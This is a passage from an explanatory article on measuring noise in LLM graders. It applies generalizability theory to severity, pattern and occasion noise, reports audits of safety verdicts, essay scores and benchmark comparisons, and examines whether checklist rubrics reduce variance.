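Most people who use an LLM grader pick one model and one prompt and stay with them. If they test its consistency by running it again, they see only the occasion noise, which is 0.25 of the 1.10 in the example. The other 0.85 comes from the grader's overall severity and its tendency to score particular answers higher or lower. These are the same on every run, so for these users the 0.85 is constant error that re-running the grader can't reveal.

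In the example, the severe grader's scores for the terse answer would vary around 5.7. A user who averaged a hundred runs would get very close to that number and could reasonably conclude that the measurement was precise. But the graders as a group score the answer 7.0, and the user could not discover the 1.3-point difference without trying another grader.

Kishore's tutorial shows how far agreement between repeated runs can exceed the reliability of a single score, using simulated scores with variances Kishore set in advance. Five runs of the same model and prompt had a median Krippendorff's alpha of .93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when Kishore counted differences between models and prompts as error, the reliability of a single score was only .74. Because the scores are simulated, these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real graders.

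When the same grader scores every answer, level noise doesn't affect the order of the answers, because a severe grader lowers all the scores equally. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which had seven models score the same texts, leaves stable differences in severity out of its reliability measure for this reason. Severity does matter when a score has to clear a fixed pass mark. Stable pattern noise changes the order because the grader penalises some answers more than others.

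This constant error measures how far a grader's scores are from the average grader's, which may differ from how far they are from the correct scores. A grader may be stricter than the rest because it alone detects a common mistake.

### Generalizability theory

The method comes from educational testing, where it is called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in a 1963 article and set it out in full in a 1972 book. The older approach, classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Brennan (1992) explains in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory* that the newer theory divides this error by source. Each source is called a facet, so in an LLM audit the grader is one facet and the prompt can be another.

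The theory replaces the true score with a universe score, the average over every observation that the decision-maker would have accepted. *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes Cronbach and colleagues, who describe a universe of observations, "any of which would have yielded a usable basis for the decision". For an LLM grader, this universe might be all runs of all current models with any reasonable wording of the rubric. Someone who uses one grader has one sample from this universe and usually treats that sample as the whole.

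The work has two stages. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components from a crossed design. A decision study, or D study, uses them to project the error of other designs, including ones nobody has run. For a grade averaged over several graders, each with the same number of runs, the projection is:

relative error variance = item-by-grader ÷ graders + residual ÷ (graders × runs)

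absolute error variance = relative error variance + grader ÷ graders

Here "item-by-grader", "residual" and "grader" are the variance components, and "graders" and "runs" are counts. Relative error applies when only the order of the answers matters. Absolute error applies when the score itself matters, as with a pass mark, so it includes differences in how harshly the graders score. Adding graders shrinks every term, but adding runs shrinks only the residual term.

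Brennan works through a hypothetical writing test in which several raters mark each student's essays on several topics. Real differences between students have a variance of .25. Students' relative standing changes a lot from topic to topic, with a variance of .15, but little from rater to rater, with a variance of .04. The residual variance is .12. With three topics and two raters, the relative error variance is .15 ÷ 3 + .04 ÷ 2 + .12 ÷ 6 = .09. The generalizability coefficient is the real variance divided by the sum of the real variance and the relative error variance, which is .25 ÷ .34, or .74.

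Brennan then projects the results for six topics. The error falls to .055 and the coefficient rises to .82. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard tool of classical test theory, gives a coefficient of .85. This is too high because the formula assumes that doubling the number of topics halves all the error, but adding topics doesn't reduce the error from raters who consistently prefer different students.

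A D study can also show how to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and models. In Kishore's simulation, four calls per answer gave a coefficient of .84 with four prompts on one model, and .88 with two prompts on each of two models. The better choice depends on the variance components, so an auditor has to estimate them first. Messing found that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full study 4.5 times larger.

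The projections are only as accurate as the estimated variance components, which Shavelson and Webb call the "Achilles heel" of the theory. An audit may contain hundreds of answers but only a handful of graders, so its estimate of level noise is particularly uncertain. Kishore used three models and estimated the variance in severity at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding more answers would barely narrow that interval, because the audit would still have only three severities to compare.

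Variance estimates can come out negative, although a true variance can't be. This happens when graders' averages for the same answers differ by less than their occasion noise would predict. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable but note that it biases the results. They favour Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values.

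### Whether the graders are a sample or the whole instrument

The auditor also has to decide whether the graders in the audit represent a wider group. If they do, statisticians call the grader facet random, and disagreement between graders counts as error. If the auditor will always use these graders and makes no claim about any others, the facet is fixed, and the graders' average preferences become part of what the score measures.

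Treating the models as fixed rather than as a sample can change the apparent reliability without changing any scores. In Kishore's simulation, a panel of three models with four prompts had a coefficient of .93 when the models were treated as a sample and .98 when they were treated as fixed. The higher figure is correct only for a narrower claim about this panel's scores.

Brennan points out that if every facet is fixed, the measurement has no error by definition, since there is nothing left over which to generalise. He adds, "No measurement procedure is that precise!" Someone who runs one grader with one prompt and gets the same verdict every time is in much the same position. The consistency is real, but it comes from leaving out every other grader that might have disagreed.

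### Why one run is not enough

If each grader scores each answer only once, the auditor can't separate the item-by-grader term (stable pattern noise) from the residual (occasion noise). In the worked example, the auditor would find a combined variance of 0.74 but couldn't tell whether it was 0.49 pattern noise and 0.25 occasion noise, or all one kind. The split matters because averaging repeated scores from the same grader reduces occasion noise but not stable pattern noise.

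Published studies often use only one run. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven AI models score 120 essays by students of Chinese. Their analysis can show that raters disagree about particular essays, but its residual combines stable disagreement with chance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* also combines the two in a single residual. The 1981 study of federal judges had the same limitation, which is much easier to avoid with LLM graders. Even so, fewer than one in four of the 628 papers Anand checked stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

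### Repeats that are not really repeats

Repeated calls to a grader may return a cached reply instead of a new judgement. Anand planned three runs for each combination of answer and grader, but the service that relayed requests to the models was caching replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeat cells contained an identical stored reply, so the estimate of occasion noise was zero.

Anand discovered the caching problem through the response identifiers. If two supposedly independent calls have the same identifier, the second is a copy. Identical text alone is weaker evidence, because a consistent grader that returns only a number will often give the same one on independent calls. An auditor should therefore turn off caching before starting and check the identifiers after the first few dozen calls.

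Some of Anand's graders also returned nothing. They were reasoning models, and their reply limit was long enough for a score but not for the reasoning before it. The software reported no error, so a grader could be missing from the results but still listed in the description of the study. Counting each grader's valid replies reveals this immediately.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

The variance model was built for numerical scores. Auditors can apply it to pass-or-fail verdicts by coding them as 1 and 0, but the results then depend on the proportion of answers that pass.

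The variance of a set of 1s and 0s is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of 1s. It is 0.25 when half the answers pass and 0.056 when 94% do. The same amount of disagreement between graders is therefore a much larger share of the total variance when 94% pass.

Each component's share of the variance also depends on the statistical model. In Messing's safety audit, where 94% of verdicts were "safe", the item-by-grader component made up 44% of the variance on the ordinary scale, but 87% in a logistic model of the same data, which works with the odds of each verdict. The components ranked in the same order under both models, so the main finding holds. But Messing warns against applying the shares to data with a different base rate.

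*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) ran into a related problem with human labels. It first defines pattern noise as the standard deviation of the items' average labels. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this definition gives a pattern noise of 0.49, even though nobody disagrees. If everyone agrees that 90 are plausible, it gives 0.30. The definition measures the item component of the variance model, which isn't noise.

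As a replacement, Kejriwal and colleagues proposed measuring the spread of labels within each item, then taking the standard deviation of those spreads. This correctly gives zero when everyone agrees, but it also gives zero when people split evenly on every item, because the spread is then the same for every item. The item-by-grader component, estimated from repeated runs, has neither this problem nor that of the original measure.

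### Reliability coefficients that describe the answers

A generalizability coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, depends heavily on which answers the grader scored. In the worked example, if real differences between answers have a variance of 4, the coefficient for one grader and one run is 4 ÷ (4 + 0.49 + 0.25), or 0.84. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 1, the coefficient drops to 0.57, even though the graders are exactly as noisy as before. An auditor should therefore report the variance components, in squared points, alongside any coefficient.

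*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how far the items on a test go together. KR-20 appeals to researchers because they can compute it from one run of one grader, without knowing any correct answers. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten rubric checks was known for certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have got nearly the same mediocre result.

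The match was partly luck, because the grader's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. If the same number of errors had been scattered independently, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47. Variation in the quality of the answers had a larger effect. In simulations that kept the grader's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on that variation.

Zhu found similar problems with two other statistics that people might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. For the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts, because it also includes the possibility that a different set of rubric checks would have changed the result. Both statistics have legitimate uses in educational testing, but neither measures how often a grader is right.

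Zhu's remedy is to also compute any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, which shows the value a perfect grader would have gotten on the same answers. This requires correct verdicts for at least some of the answers.

### Adding a reference standard

To find out whether grades are correct, the auditor needs a source of answers that doesn't share the graders' faults, such as Zhu's constructed answers. In that test, the grader gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but denied credit for only 0.1% of those that were present. These two rates are more useful than a single accuracy figure because they show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict. The test also found that 25 of the grader's 85 mistakes came from five of the 130 rubric checks, which a developer could rewrite.

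When answers can't be written to order, the usual reference is human judgement, which is also noisy. Messing used nine people's judgements of whether 50 AI responses favoured one country over another. The nine agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), so one person's labels would have been a poor standard for the LLM graders. The nine people's combined judgement had a reliability of 0.85.

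Using another language model as the reference is risky. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked models which compliance rules a fixed computer check could settle and which needed judgement. Agreement with a reference model rose from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, but the proportion of rules that a fixed check could actually settle did not change. Rhodes concludes that the reference model shared the blind spots of the models it was meant to check.

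The variance components also don't show faults that all the graders share. Kishore gave every simulated grader a preference for longer answers, which raised scores by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Because the graders shared this preference, it went into the item term and made them look more reliable. Their average still correlated at .88 with human scores. Kishore detected the preference only by testing whether the gap between LLM and human scores grew with length, and recommends a similar test for any irrelevant feature that graders might reward.

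The components don't show whether a majority vote would be right either. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this also depends on how often the calls split evenly and whether they lean towards the correct answer. If a grader gets an item wrong on 70% of runs, a majority vote over many runs will make its verdict on that item more consistent, but almost always wrong.

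## Where audits find the variance

Three large audits from 2026 used crossed designs with repeated runs, so they can separate the kinds of noise. In all three, scores varied more between graders than between repeated runs of the same grader. On safety verdicts, graders differed mostly in how they judged particular answers, while on essays they differed at least as much in overall severity.

### Safety verdicts: agreement on the total, disagreement on the cases

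The three graders in Messing's safety audit were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 141 replies that they judged, under five prompts and three temperatures, covered 12 kinds of hazard. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the variance of a single verdict breaks down roughly like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Item-by-grader (stable pattern noise) | 43.9% |
| Residual (mostly occasion noise) | 28% |
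| Differences between replies about the same hazard | 18% |
| Differences between hazards | 4% |
| Item-by-prompt wording | 4% |
| Everything else, including graders' severity and temperature | 2% |

Level noise is under 1%, so the three graders called almost the same proportion of replies safe, but they often failed different replies. A developer who compared only the graders' pass rates would have concluded they were interchangeable.

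Prompt wording mattered little, but the test may have understated its effect because Claude Haiku wrote the alternative wordings. Messing notes that a model's paraphrases may resemble each other more than instructions written by different people. Occasion noise depended heavily on the subject, with a residual variance of 0.001 for replies giving specialised advice and 0.033 for replies about sex crimes.

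To test whether mistakes by weaker graders could explain the pattern noise, Messing gave 24 of the replies to nine graders in three groups. Item-by-grader disagreement made up 24% of the variance for the original trio, 28% for three open-weight models, and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models clearly didn't remove the disagreement. It is harder to say whether they increased it, because these are shares of the total variance, and a share can grow when the other components shrink. The sample was also small, and the original trio's share was 24% on these replies but 44% on the full set.

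The shares of variance also change with the task. When the same three graders rated how conservative 150 answers to political questions were, on a scale of 1 to 5, differences between the answers accounted for 72% of the variance, pattern noise for 13%, occasion noise for 9% and level noise for 2%. In both tasks the graders could write only a few characters, so neither result covers graders that reason before giving a verdict.

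### Essay scores: a 219-point difference in severity

An August 2026 audit of essay grading found much more level noise. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, three times. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays by school students. The researchers preregistered their main tests, committing to the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

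ENEM essays get up to 1,000 points, the sum of five criteria marked in steps of 40. The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between the two models averages about 44 points per criterion, slightly more than one step.

Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a grader, would have missed this difference in severity, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 graders' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Llama's correlation was .50 and Sonnet's was .53, so someone choosing between them by correlation would have thought them nearly equivalent.

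| Source | Variance (squared points) | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay and its topic | 14,552 | 60% | 121 points |
| The grader's severity (level noise) | 4,048 | 17% | 64 points |
| Grader-by-essay and grader-by-topic (stable pattern noise) | 3,716 | 15% | 61 points |
| Repeated runs (occasion noise) | 1,877 | 8% | 43 points |

These components imply that two runs of the same grader would correlate at about .91 on average, and single runs of two different graders at about .72. The graders' correlations with the human scores were lower, at around .5.

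The last of these figures partly reflects noise in the human scores. The English essays give a better idea of how much, because two trained people marked each one. Across the four sets of these essays, the best LLM graders' scores correlated with the first person's at .51 to .69, and the second person's scores correlated with the first's at .62 to .77. The best LLM graders were not far behind the second person, and on one set they did better.

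The two human raters, however, were much closer to each other in severity. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 LLM graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally span a wider range than two, so the researchers also compared standard deviations. The LLM graders' standard deviation was still about 8 to 15 times as large.

A grader's severity can vary with the rubric's wording, the essay set and the quality of the essay, so a developer can't rely on measuring it once. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the graders' order from lenient to severe, though rewording the Portuguese one barely changed it. Five of the 11 graders also changed noticeably in severity between the Portuguese and English essays, relative to the spread of human scores. Graders were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four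 English sets, showed no such tendency in a third, and were harsher on weak essays in the fourth.

The audit is limited because the graders' replies were too short to include reasoning and all the graders ran on one company's platform. The researchers also selected essays to cover the range of human scores, and they expect the graders' share of the variance would have been smaller in a random sample.

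### What a version change does

Five pairs of graders in the essay audit were an older model and its successor. All five successors scored the same ENEM essays differently on average, by more than chance would explain:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
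| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the change between versions is unpredictable, even within one model family. Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its average fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Staying on the old version is not always possible. The provider cut off the researchers' access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

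Agreement with human scores changed clearly in four of the five cases, although the researchers had predicted that it would stay the same when severity shifted. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that is partly sensitive to severity. A developer who tracks this measure would therefore probably notice a change, but wouldn't learn whether the new grader was stricter or more lenient.

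A second study of model updates seems to conflict with the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy on these choices changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant.

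The two findings are compatible, because a grader that becomes stricter marks both answers down and can still prefer the same one. But the MiniMax releases may also have been more alike than the models in the essay audit. Yang and colleagues didn't measure severity, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. In the essay audit, the platform controlled both the model and the software serving it, so the audit can't show which one caused a shift.

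### Why more questions stop helping

Benchmarks raise a different problem, because their users want to know which system is better rather than what mark one answer deserves. The September 2026 audit whose first repeats turned out to be cached replies measured how well LLM graders can tell systems apart. It collected 373,019 judgements of 42 systems, each pairing one of 14 models with one of three sets of instructions. One part of the audit had 59 systems, including duplicates added as a check. Nine graders scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, plus others the auditor had selected because systems' answers to them differed in quality.

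The variance model needs a new term here, system-by-grader. This is a grader's lasting preference for one system over another, compared with what the other graders think of them. A grader that likes headings and bullet points will favour a system that uses them on every question. With *S* for the variance between systems, *I* for items and *G* for graders, the reliability of the comparison is:

reliability = *S* ÷ (*S* + *SI* ÷ items + *SG* ÷ graders + *SIG* ÷ (items × graders) + residual ÷ (items × graders × runs))

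Here *SI*, *SG* and *SIG* are the variances of the interactions. *SI*, for instance, is large when different systems do well on different questions. A grader's overall severity doesn't appear, because it affects every system equally.

As the number of items grows, every error term shrinks towards zero except *SG* ÷ graders. With a single grader, the reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = *S* ÷ (*S* + *SG*)

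On MT-Bench, *S* was about 0.044 squared points. The audit's published reliabilities imply that *SG* was about 0.029 and that the terms that shrink with more items added up to about 0.65. If one grader scored 30 questions once, the error variance would be 0.029 + 0.65 ÷ 30, or 0.051, giving a reliability of 0.46. Reliability would rise to 0.58 with 300 questions and 0.60 with 3,000, and adding more questions would barely increase it further.

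Adding graders lowers the *SG* term, but its benefit is similarly limited when there are few questions. On 30 MT-Bench questions, even an unlimited number of graders could reach a reliability of only about 0.82, because the *SI* term would remain. This is why the audit estimated that reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take as many as 25 graders.

The ceiling formula is just algebra and holds for any set of graders, but its value depends on which graders the auditor admits. The auditor's main result uses only the six current models, leaving out the weak one, the outdated one and a duplicate of another grader reached through a different provider:

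| Questions | Ceiling, all nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The auditor's selected set | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The six-grader column is more useful for choosing a grader, and single graders look fairly good in it on everything except MT-Bench. But the six graders came from only two companies, and graders from a wider range of developers might disagree more. The Arena-Hard figures are less certain than the others because they are based on 17 questions.

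The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. More than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the three sets of instructions rather than from the models, so comparing only the models lowers the ceiling with all nine graders from 0.60 to 0.40. Having graders choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems.

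A reliable comparison can still be wrong. The auditor also applied the method to SummEval, an older collection of machine-written summaries that human experts had rated. Going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the ranking's correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Whether to add questions or graders

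In April, Messing recommended adding items before adding runs. Doubling the number of replies in the safety test would cut the variance of the overall result by 39%, while five more runs of each call would cut it by less than 0.1%. The benchmark audit found that extra items soon stop helping, but that result concerns a different quantity.

Messing estimated an average, the proportion of replies that the graders called safe. If a grader is too harsh on some replies and too lenient on others, its errors offset each other in the average, so even a large item-by-grader component shrinks as replies are added. The benchmark audit estimated the difference between two systems. A grader that favours one system's style does so on question after question, so its errors don't cancel out as questions are added. Messing's model could not have shown this because it has no system-by-grader term.

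The April calculation also treated the three graders as the whole instrument, so their differences in severity didn't count as error. The November 2026 version counts them, and the recommendation is now to add graders first and items second. Its shares describe the variance of the average score instead of a single verdict. Differences in graders' severity account for 43.8%, items for 20.8%, item-by-grader disagreement for 16.7%, prompt-by-grader disagreement for 12.4%, and repeated runs for under 0.5%. The 43.8% is close to April's 43.9% only by coincidence, because the April figure was for item-by-grader disagreement.

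Differences in severity between graders, or level noise, can be a small part of the variance in one verdict but the largest part in the average score on a long test. This is because averaging over more answers reduces pattern noise but not level noise. Suppose level noise has a variance of 0.36, stable pattern noise has a variance of 0.49, and three graders each score 141 answers. Level noise then contributes 0.36 ÷ 3, or 0.12, to the variance of the average score, while pattern noise contributes 0.49 ÷ (3 × 141), or about 0.001.

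Both audits found error that grading more items can't reduce. It comes from the grader's severity when estimating an average score, and from the grader's preference for some systems over others when comparing them.

### How the pattern compares with people

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book expects stable pattern noise to be larger than level noise in most human judgement, and occasion noise to be the smallest of the three. The prison sentences in the 1981 study of federal judges fit the first part of this, but its fines and periods of supervision are less clear. LLM graders did not show the full order in any of these four tasks, though each task matches part of it:

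| Task | Level noise | Stable pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdicts (Messing) | under 1% | 44% | 28% |
| Political ratings from 1 to 5 (Messing) | 2% | 13% | 9% |
| Political comparisons of two answers (Messing) | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| ENEM essay scores | 17% | 15% | 8% |

Stable pattern noise exceeds level noise in the first three rows. In the essay audit, level noise is slightly larger. The ENEM row is the only one where occasion noise is the smallest component.

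Messing's figures for occasion noise are probably too high. They come from the residual, which also contains any interactions the statistical model leaves out, such as a grader reacting to one wording of the prompt on one particular reply. They also include runs at a temperature of 1.0.

Occasion noise is hard to compare between LLM graders and people, because developers can reduce it in an LLM by lowering the temperature, and human judges have no equivalent setting. In the essay audit, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the grader. It had little effect on severity, changing no grader's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

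LLM graders also appear more consistent with themselves than people are. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the 12 essay graders needed one run to reach a reliability of .80 across repeats, and the other three needed two. When the pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only .61. Reading biopsies and scoring essays are different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.

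On SummEval, where people and models rated the same summaries, LLM graders disagreed less than people did about which systems were better. The variance from raters favouring different systems was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM graders, 0.34 times for human experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. On the English essays, however, the trained human raters were much closer to each other in severity than the models were. Training is a likely reason, since exam raters learn to apply a common scale and the LLM graders had only the written rubric.

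People without such training can be very noisy. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony says only about a quarter of the variation in employees' performance ratings reflects their actual performance, and the rest is noise. In the ENEM audit, the essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. That 60% includes any mistakes the graders shared, so it does not measure how much of a score reflects the quality of the writing.

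## Whether splitting a grade into separate criteria reduces noise

Checklists have made different graders rank models more alike, but there is little evidence yet that they make a grader more consistent with itself. In theory, a grade built from many small verdicts should be less noisy than one overall judgement. If the checklist contains the wrong criteria, however, the grades will be very consistent but wrong.

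### The arithmetic of combined criteria

A holistic grader has to identify an answer's strengths and faults and decide how much each one matters. Both steps can vary. The same grader might pass an answer with a missing source on one run because the explanation is clear, then fail it on the next because the source is missing. Two graders can also consistently disagree about which fault is worse, a difference called stable pattern noise.

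With a checklist, the grader answers a series of narrow questions, such as whether the response cites a source, and a program combines the verdicts. Structured interviews work the same way when each part is scored separately. Because the program always uses the same weights, the weighting adds no variation. The individual verdicts can still vary, but some of that variation averages out.

Take a rubric with *m* yes-or-no criteria, and suppose that on any run the grader passes the answer on each of them with probability *p*. If the score is the proportion of criteria passed, its variance between runs is:

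variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *m*]

Here *r* is the correlation across runs between verdicts on different criteria. The formula comes from summing *m* variances, each equal to *p*(1 − *p*), and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rp*(1 − *p*), then dividing the total by *m*².

A single coin-flip verdict (*p* = 0.5) has a standard deviation of 0.50. With ten such criteria, the standard deviation of the score is 0.16 if the verdicts vary independently and 0.37 if *r* is 0.5. A hundred criteria would reduce this to 0.05 in the independent case but only to 0.36 when *r* is 0.5, because half of the variance is shared by all the criteria.

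Few real answers are borderline on every criterion. If eight of the ten verdicts never change and the other two are independent coin flips, the standard deviation of the score is only 0.07.

The 0.50 figure is for a single pass-or-fail verdict, so these figures don't prove that a checklist is less noisy than a holistic score. If a holistic grader marks from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.11 of the range, which is lower than the standard deviation for the average of ten independent coin flips. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how uncertain the individual verdicts are and how strongly they are correlated, which only repeated runs can show.

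### How the combining rule can add noise

Many checklists fail an answer if it misses any criterion, rather than scoring the proportion passed. Suppose an answer passes each of ten checks on 95% of runs, independently. It then passes all ten on only 60% of runs (0.95 to the power of ten). Although each check looks reliable on its own, two runs reach different overall verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.40), close to the 50% expected from coin flips.

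The same ten verdicts give very different results under other rules:

| Rule | Typical result | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only if all ten checks pass | Passes 60% of runs | Two runs disagree 48% of the time |
| Pass if at least nine checks pass | Passes 91% of runs | Two runs disagree 16% of the time |
| Score is the proportion of checks passed | Averages 0.95 | Standard deviation of 0.07 |

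Correlation between the checks makes an average score noisier, but it makes the verdict more consistent under the strictest rule, which requires every check to pass. If all ten verdicts always changed together, the answer would pass in 95% of runs, and two runs would disagree less than 10% of the time.

Lasting errors multiply in the same way. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude models grade an AI agent's reports on security weaknesses in made-up cloud systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. When every check had to pass, a checklist drafted by a model passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, and three rounds of rewording the checks didn't change that rate. Allowing one failed check raised it to 69.4% without changing the verdict on any individual check.

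Most of those failures were not random, since rerunning the same checklist changed between 0% and 3.2% of its answers. But at the 3.2% rate, rerunning ten independent checks still has a 28% chance of changing at least one answer.

### What repeated runs show

The direct test would be to have one grader mark the same answers several times holistically and several times criterion by criterion, using the same standards, and to compare the variance between runs. No published experiment seems to have reported this. Asgari and colleagues came close to this test. They presented identical checks either as a list or as a single paragraph and ran many of the conditions twice, but they compared the two formats by how many correct answers passed rather than by the variance between runs.

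Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, varied the instructions while keeping the grader and the answers fixed. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions, with at least two identical runs per set. It judged every pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie.

| Instructions | Outcomes that changed on an identical rerun |
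|---|---|
| Arena-Hard's usual criteria, reasoning first | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first, reasoning first | 19.3% |
| Usual criteria, verdict only | 5.6% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first, verdict only | 2.0% |

Changing the criteria barely affected repeatability. Rerunning the grader with the same criteria changed about 20% of outcomes, whichever of the two sets it used. Switching between the sets changed 26.9%, so most of the apparent effect of the new criteria was occasion noise.

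Asking for the verdict alone made the grader much more consistent. Under the usual criteria, the shorter instructions also left out steps such as writing a reference answer, so this is not purely an effect of removing the reasoning. The grader's share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the more consistent grader was not clearly better.

Yorke's experiment doesn't test splitting, because all eight sets of instructions asked for one overall verdict. It does show that a good test would have to control how much the grader writes before each verdict. A checklist usually changes that amount as well as what the grader looks for, and the amount may matter more for repeatability.

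*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the essay audit with the 219-point range in severity, includes both kinds of grading. The main scores, which had occasion noise of 43 points, were totals of five competency scores. Eleven of the graders also gave 125 of the essays a single holistic mark out of 1,000. Sunkavalli reports how holistic marking changed the graders' severity but not how much the holistic marks varied when grading was repeated, so the audit can't show which method was more consistent.

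The change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the grader, or very roughly from −140 to +75 points. A school that replaced holistic marking with separate competencies could therefore see its average scores move as much as they would after a change of model version.

Studies that repeat verdicts on individual criteria are easier to find. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models grade essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and other texts one criterion at a time, then repeated about 529 of these verdicts eight days later. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict 97.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 83.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 80.4%.

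The differences are partly due to how the models were run. Luna ran at a temperature of 1.0, which its provider requires, and a relay service sent DeepSeek's requests to a different mix of providers on the two dates. Even so, two of the three graders each changed about a sixth or more of their verdicts, so asking a narrower question doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict.

For holistic grading, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that even the best models' ratings of single responses disagreed between runs about a quarter of the time. The per-criterion figures above aren't directly comparable, because the graders, texts and scales all differ. We also can't use a lower rate of disagreement per criterion to work out how much the total varies.

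Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two ways of using a split rubric. Luna's repeated verdicts matched on 86.6% of 82 cases when each criterion had its own call, and on 83.7% of 392 cases when a single call returned a verdict for every criterion. The two methods were tested on different cases and the first sample was small, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Halo when one call covers every criterion

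The most likely cause of a high run-to-run correlation is the halo effect. When a grader judges all the criteria in one call, its earlier verdicts are in its context as it writes the later ones, so a first verdict that is harsh by chance can lower the rest.

Scores on different criteria would be correlated even without a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's quality, each grader's severity and each competency's difficulty, and measured the remaining correlation. It ranged from .15 to .49 across the 12 graders.

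Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved this. On 125 essays, the median for six cheaper graders fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved. This required five calls per essay instead of one.

Sunkavalli didn't report whether the total scores became more repeatable. The leftover correlation reflects both impressions that arise by chance on one run and impressions that a grader forms of the same essay every time, and only the first kind is occasion noise. If the run-to-run correlation fell by the same amount, from .31 to .16, the formula for combined criteria implies that the standard deviation of a five-part total would fall by about 14%, which would be useful but much smaller than the halving of halo suggests.

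LLM graders may not show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that they showed at least as much as trained human raters, but it compared scores from different essays and different rubrics. When both groups scored the same traits of the same English essays, the LLM graders showed less halo. Their median was .19 on one set of essays, compared with .36 and .47 for the human raters, and .37 on another set, compared with .53 and .59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because the same human raters' figures changed greatly depending on whether the statistical model analysed them alone or together with the LLM graders.

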